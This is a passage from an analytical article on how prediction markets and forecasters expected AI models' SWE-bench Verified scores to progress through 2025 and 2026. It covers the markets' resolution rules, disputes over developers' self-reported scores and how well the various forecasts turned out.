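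At 90%, it is also unclear whether Claude Mythos Preview counts, because few people can use it. AlanTuring's and CampbellHutcheson's markets have no rule about public release, so its 93.9% could count if AlanTuring found Anthropic credible and CampbellHutcheson accepted a system card as a press release. Under SG's rules, a trader could object that outsiders can't verify the score of a model they can't run. Manifold's question has a condition about "realistic deployment constraints", which might exclude a restricted model, and running one at maximum effort might cost more than a human's wages.

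The Manifold question about Mythos-level models does require a qualifying model to be open to users in at least the US, without a waitlist. Mythos Preview therefore didn't qualify, even though its scores set the threshold. But if Anthropic released it to everyone, or released a successor that the company presented as at least as capable, the market would resolve at once without any leaderboard scores.

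### Should a market accept developers' own scores?

Speed is one reason to accept self-reported scores. Anthropic announced Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% on the day it released the model. Willison describes the official leaderboard as infrequently updated, and the full run he reported came out almost three months later. A market that relies on a leaderboard can also miss a record if the leaderboard omits the model that set it. That run left out GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's best coding model at the time, perhaps because it wasn't yet available through OpenAI's API.

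Developers also have a reason to find a scaffold that suits their model, and programmers use good tools in practice. An outside result suggests that Opus 4.5 could do better than its bash-only score of 76.8%. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*, a page by a company that sells coding tools, lists Opus 4.5 at 79.2% in a scaffold called Live-SWE-agent. That score is slightly closer to Anthropic's figure than to the bash-only one, but still below 80%.

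The case against accepting self-reported scores is that developers choose how to run the test and which result to announce. For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic said it reported the higher of the scores with and without extended thinking. Scores chosen this way are hard to compare. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 69.8% according to Vals AI (as listed by Verdent), 72.8% on the bash-only leaderboard, and 77.2% or 82.0% according to Anthropic. The lowest and highest of these scores differ by 61 tasks. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety says it tests every model in the same setup to compare them fairly.

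A trader in Manifold's bracket question made a related complaint after betting Ṁ500 on a best score of 75% to 85%. According to the Manifold page, the trader called the benchmark "low quality despite the 'verified' name" and pointed out that OpenAI reported its score on only 477 of the 500 tasks. None of the rules in the table covers missing tasks. The missing tasks could have mattered here, because GPT-5's 74.9% was just below the 75% boundary between two ranges, and its score on all 500 could have been as high as 76.1%.

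Leaving out tasks probably has little effect on scores in practice. Epoch AI's SWE-bench page describes it as fairly common. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks. When Epoch removed its 16 excluded tasks from GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard result, the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. But OpenAI left out a different number, and the trader was right that a developer shouldn't be able to choose the test set without a rule.

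Official leaderboards also have problems. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) covers 79 entries for SWE-bench Verified and reports that many of their designs are unclear because submitters don't have to document them in detail. The bash-only leaderboard is more uniform, but the SWE-bench team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of its scaffold aren't necessarily comparable.

A developer's score from one attempt per task is reasonable evidence of whether AI can reach 80% at all, and waiting for a leaderboard mostly adds delay. A common setup matters much more for judging which lab has the best model. CampbellHutcheson's question compares labs but relies on press releases, in which every lab uses its own setup.

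### What happens if the benchmark is renamed or abandoned?

On 23 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, JaundicedBaboon's Manifold question gained a new rule. A trader called Dssc linked to the announcement and asked how the market would resolve if the benchmark were discontinued and Sonnet 5 never got a score, or if the benchmark's makers changed or renamed it. JaundicedBaboon replied that the market would resolve NO if the benchmark were renamed and Claude then scored 85%. Manifold's automatic summary of the reply extends this to any significant update to the benchmark.

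Nobody answered the first question. If the score was missing, the market could resolve NO, because Sonnet 5 never exceeded 85%, or it could be cancelled. A trading bot nevertheless assumed that JaundicedBaboon had promised NO in both cases, and put the risk at 10% to 15%. It also gave Sonnet 5's current score as 82.1%, without a source.

The Mythos-level question has rules for benchmarks that are no longer "actively maintained". If fewer than three of the five remain, a model has to match Mythos Preview on all that do, and if none remain the market is cancelled. But a benchmark can stay active while its leaderboard closes to most developers. According to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, a summary of the team's submission rules, the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has accepted entries only from academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications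 since 18 November 2025. The restriction began six days before Anthropic announced its 80.9% score. A company can't submit its own result, but its model can still appear if the SWE-bench team or an academic group runs it.

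## What did traders expect, and how did the questions resolve?

Most traders and forecasters overestimated progress in 2025. They typically predicted a best score of 85% to 90% by the end of the year, but the final figure from AI Digest, which decides Manifold's own market, was 80.9%. In December 2025, a much smaller group of traders underestimated the next year's progress, giving AI a 45% chance of scoring 95% by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 5 had reached that score by 1 September.

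### Prices and outcomes

In this table, volume is the total amount traders had bet by the date shown. "Implied" means the outcome follows from the market's rules and the published scores, without a recorded decision. The cash version used sweepcash (𝕊), which winners could exchange for dollars one to one, minus a 5% fee.

| Market | Date of prices | Traders | Volume | Main prices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
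| Manifold, best score of 2025 (cash) | 12 February 2025 | 15 | 𝕊314 | 24% on 75–85%, 29% on 85–90%, 29% on 90–100% | Paid out at these prices |
| Manifold, best score of 2025 (mana) | 29 October 2025 | 51 | Ṁ57,000 | 59% on 75–85%, 31% on 85–90%, 5% on 90–100% | Implied: 75–85% |
| SG, top score in 2025 | Probably July 2025 or earlier | 17 | Ṁ37,000 | 37% on 70–84%, 54% on 85–95%, 7% above 95% | Implied: 70–84% |
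| CampbellHutcheson, best lab of 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | 11 | Ṁ6,906 | 95% on Anthropic | Anthropic, 31 January 2026 |
| AlanTuring, year of 95% | December 2025 | 5 | Ṁ597 | 41% on 2026, 23% on 2027 | See next row |
| AlanTuring, year of 95% | 9 May 2026 | 8 | Ṁ1,500 | 82% on 2026, 7% on 2027 | Implied: 2026 |
| JaundicedBaboon, Sonnet 5 above 85% | 19 April 2026 | 17 | Ṁ832 | 52% | See next row |
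| JaundicedBaboon, Sonnet 5 above 85% | May 2026 | 18 | Ṁ897 | 61% | Closes 31 December 2026 |

At the end of October 2025, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025* gave a score of 90% that year only a 5% chance, and even that may be too high. They also gave almost 5% to scores below 75%, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2% a month earlier. To correct a price of 3%, a trader has to tie up Ṁ0.97 per share to win Ṁ0.03. Few people bother, so the prices of outcomes with almost no chance tend to stay a little above zero.

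Traders gave reaching 80% a chance of between 36%, if they expected every score in the 75% to 85% range to fall short of it, and 95%, if they expected every one to reach it. A rough estimate is about 74%, assuming they thought all scores between the record of 77.2% and 85% were equally likely, since about 64% of those scores are above 80%. The actual figure was perhaps lower, because small improvements are usually more likely than large ones. Anthropic announced its score of 80.9% less than four weeks later.

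Traders had been far more optimistic in February, when Manifold closed the cash version. At its close, they gave a 58% chance of a score of at least 85%, including a 29% chance of 90% or more. Manifold paid out every share at its closing price instead of waiting for the result. Traders therefore received 𝕊0.24 for a share in the 75% to 85% range, which would have paid 𝕊1 at the end of the year, and 𝕊0.29 for a share in either of the two higher ranges, which would have paid nothing. Little money was at stake, and one trader had complained that "you can only bet pennies".

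SG's prices look more optimistic than Manifold's October prices, but they are probably older. The copy is dated 30 October 2025 but lists 17 traders, the same number as Manifold's July copy, and Manifold's August copy already lists 19. With the record still below 75%, these traders gave a 61% chance to a score of at least 85%. None of the answer ranges starts at 80% or 90%, so the chance of reaching 80% could have been anywhere from 61% to 98%, and the chance of reaching 90% anywhere from 7% to 61%. The answer is 70% to 84% whether SG accepts the 80.9% or the 82.0% that Sonnet 4.5 scored with parallel sampling. Traders had thought this range less likely than a higher score.

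The best-lab market resolved to Anthropic, as traders expected. Anthropic had stood at 95% since at least mid-December, and the market's volume barely changed before it resolved. The most successful trader Manifold lists made Ṁ507.

### What traders argued about

Before the cash version closed, one trader in Manifold's market argued that some developer had already passed 75% privately or could do so with a couple of months of engineering and no new model. The trader thought the result would then depend on how many tasks were faulty, with a score above 90% likely if 3% were and unlikely if 7% were.

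This argument assumes that no system can pass a faulty task. If 7% of tasks are faulty, the maximum score is 93%, and a system has to solve nearly all the other tasks to reach 90%. Brand and Denain later estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty, and OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 16.4%, so by this argument 90% should have been very hard or impossible to reach. The forecast was right for 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% the following April, so faulty tasks did not set a fixed limit.

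Faulty tasks may not explain why the record stopped at 80.9% in 2025. Epoch AI found that the models it ran had together solved 87% of the tasks, about 30 more than Opus 4.5 solved, though no single model necessarily solved that many.

Other traders looked at how slowly the record was rising. According to a comment from early 2025, the top score on the official leaderboard jumped from 54.2% to 62.2% in December, gained a couple of points in the first half of January, and then did not change for over 30 days. According to a later comment, it gained only 2.4 points over three months.

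The leaderboard didn't include o3's higher score, but the traders were right that progress had stalled. Claude Sonnet 4's one-attempt score in May 2025 was one point higher than the 71.7% OpenAI had announced for o3 five months earlier.

By autumn, a trader in SG's Manifold market was making the same argument about announced scores. The record had risen from about 71% to about 74% since o3, and the trader had "no idea" why anyone expected a "magical 11% leap" in the next three months. A gain of 11 points would have taken the record to 85%, the start of SG's next range.

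The trader was right about the range, but progress did speed up. The record rose by six points between GPT-5's 74.9% in August and the end of the year, nearly twice its gain in the eight months before. A leap of more than 11 points also came about three months after the deadline, when Mythos Preview raised the record by 13.

### The markets that ran into 2026

Mythos Preview's score left AI about six tasks short of 95%. In AlanTuring's market, the probability traders gave to 2026 doubled from 41% in December 2025 to 82% in May. The average expected date, which Manifold calculates from the market's probabilities, moved from 5 December 2027 to 10 December 2026.

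Both dates were too late, since Vals AI had scored Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% by 1 September 2026. Vals AI is an outside tester that runs every model in the same public scaffold, so it should qualify as a "credible source" under AlanTuring's rules. If it does, the market resolves to 2026.

Traders in JaundicedBaboon's market also grew more confident that Claude Sonnet 5 would exceed 85%. A trading bot bought shares at 36% in mid-March 2026, and the price reached 52% in April and 61% in May. These prices reflect very little trading. Between the April and May copies, the market gained one trader and Ṁ65 in volume, so one or two small bets could account for the nine-point rise. The market can resolve YES only on a score by Sonnet 5 itself, not by another Claude model.

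### Impossible prices in the older questions

When few people trade, the odds can contradict each other, as they did in firstuserhere's questions about the original SWE-bench. In the question that allows assistance, 21 traders had bet Ṁ6,325, and Manifold showed a 72% chance of reaching 80% and a 77% chance of reaching 85%. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because an AI that reaches 85% has also reached 80%.

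A trader could have made a guaranteed profit from this mistake by buying a YES share in the 80% market for about Ṁ0.72 and a NO share in the 85% market for about Ṁ0.23, a total of Ṁ0.95. The YES share pays Ṁ1 if the best score reaches 80%, and the NO share pays Ṁ1 if it stays below 85%, so the trader gets at least Ṁ1 back in every case. Both shares pay if the score lands in between. But the guaranteed profit was about 5%, the trader might have had to wait until 2027 to collect it, and each purchase would have moved the price and reduced the gain. The error persisted because traders could earn more with the same mana elsewhere.

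The question without assistance had the same fault in more than one place, despite a slightly larger volume of Ṁ8,674. Besides the mismatch between 80% and 90%, Manifold's copy from April 2025 shows 93% for reaching 70% and 95% for reaching 75%. Differences of a few points in such markets are therefore not meaningful. Traders gave a 93% chance of reaching 80% without assistance and a 72% chance with it, a gap too large to dismiss this way. Knowing which files to edit makes the task easier, so one would expect the second figure to be higher. But developers had largely stopped testing models with that help, and traders may have doubted that anyone would ever publish a qualifying score.

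### How other forecasters did

Several groups outside Manifold also forecast SWE-bench Verified scores. AI Digest's AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, the source of Manifold's question, drew 421 respondents, many of them early in their AI careers. Metaculus hosted the same question under the title *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team ran its own round of the question there. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a forecast for mid-2025.

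| Forecast | Made | Forecasters | Prediction | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, best score of 2025 | About December 2024 | 5 | 79.8% | 80.9% | 1.1 points too low |
| AI 2025 Forecasting Survey (Epoch AI) | From December 2024 | 421 | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| Harvard group on Metaculus, best score of 2025 | 9–17 February 2025 | 10 | 94.2% | 80.9% | 13.3 points too high |
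| *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project) | April 2025 | One team | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| Metaculus, date of first 90% | February 2025 | 13 | September 2025 | 7 April 2026 | About seven months too early |
| Metaculus, date of first 90% | Later copy | 15 | 7 January 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Three months too early |
| Manifold, average date of first 95% | December 2025 | 5 | 5 December 2027 | By 1 September 2026 | At least 15 months too late |

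The predictions from Metaculus, the survey and the Harvard group are medians. The results for 90% hold only if Metaculus accepts Anthropic's own score for Mythos Preview.

The closest forecast came from only five people, so luck may have played a large part. Their middle 50% range was 74.5% to 85.4%, which is reasonably cautious for a year-long forecast. The question's last estimate on Metaculus was 81.8%, also within a point of the result.

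The Harvard students were far more confident than Manifold's traders that AI would score above 90%, and they were further off. They gave it at least a 75% chance, while traders in Manifold's cash market, which closed during the same nine days, gave it 29%. The students' lower quartile, the score they thought AI had a 75% chance of beating, was nearly ten points above the actual result.

Participants in AI Digest's survey gave three main reasons for expecting a high score. They thought coding tasks suited the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They knew developers were working specifically to raise this score. They had also seen scores on other benchmarks climb quickly through the middle of the range before levelling off near the top. Some participants started from an outdated record of 55% instead of o3's 71.7%, which should have lowered their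 forecasts, but the median forecast was still too high.

Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and is puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. Mythos Preview passed the survey's 88% just over three months after the deadline, which fits that view. Forecasters with a good overall record also guessed too high. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came tenth in the survey, but SWE-bench Verified was Vollmer's worst question relative to other participants because the forecast was too high, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, reports overestimating nearly every benchmark in the survey.

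*AI 2027* had the shortest forecast horizon but still missed by more than ten points. It predicted that the record would rise 13 points within months, from 72% to 85%, but the one-attempt record rose by 2.5. AI Futures Project called the progress "surprisingly slow". Counting Sonnet 4's 80.2% with parallel sampling would have cut the miss to about five points. No one-attempt score passed 85% until April 2026, about nine months after the forecast date.

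The Metaculus forecast for 90% was less confident than its median suggests. In February 2025, the middle 50% of forecasters' probability ran from March 2025 to July 2026, a range that includes the actual date.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, seems to have correctly predicted the month when AI would reach 80%. The commenter used a method they called "very naive", fitting a curve to past scores by model release date, and got at least 80% by November 2025, the month in which Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. The comment mentions Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it dates from mid-2024 or later. But the commenter referred only to "SWE-Bench" scores, and if those came from the original 2,294 tasks, the match with SWE-bench Verified is a coincidence.
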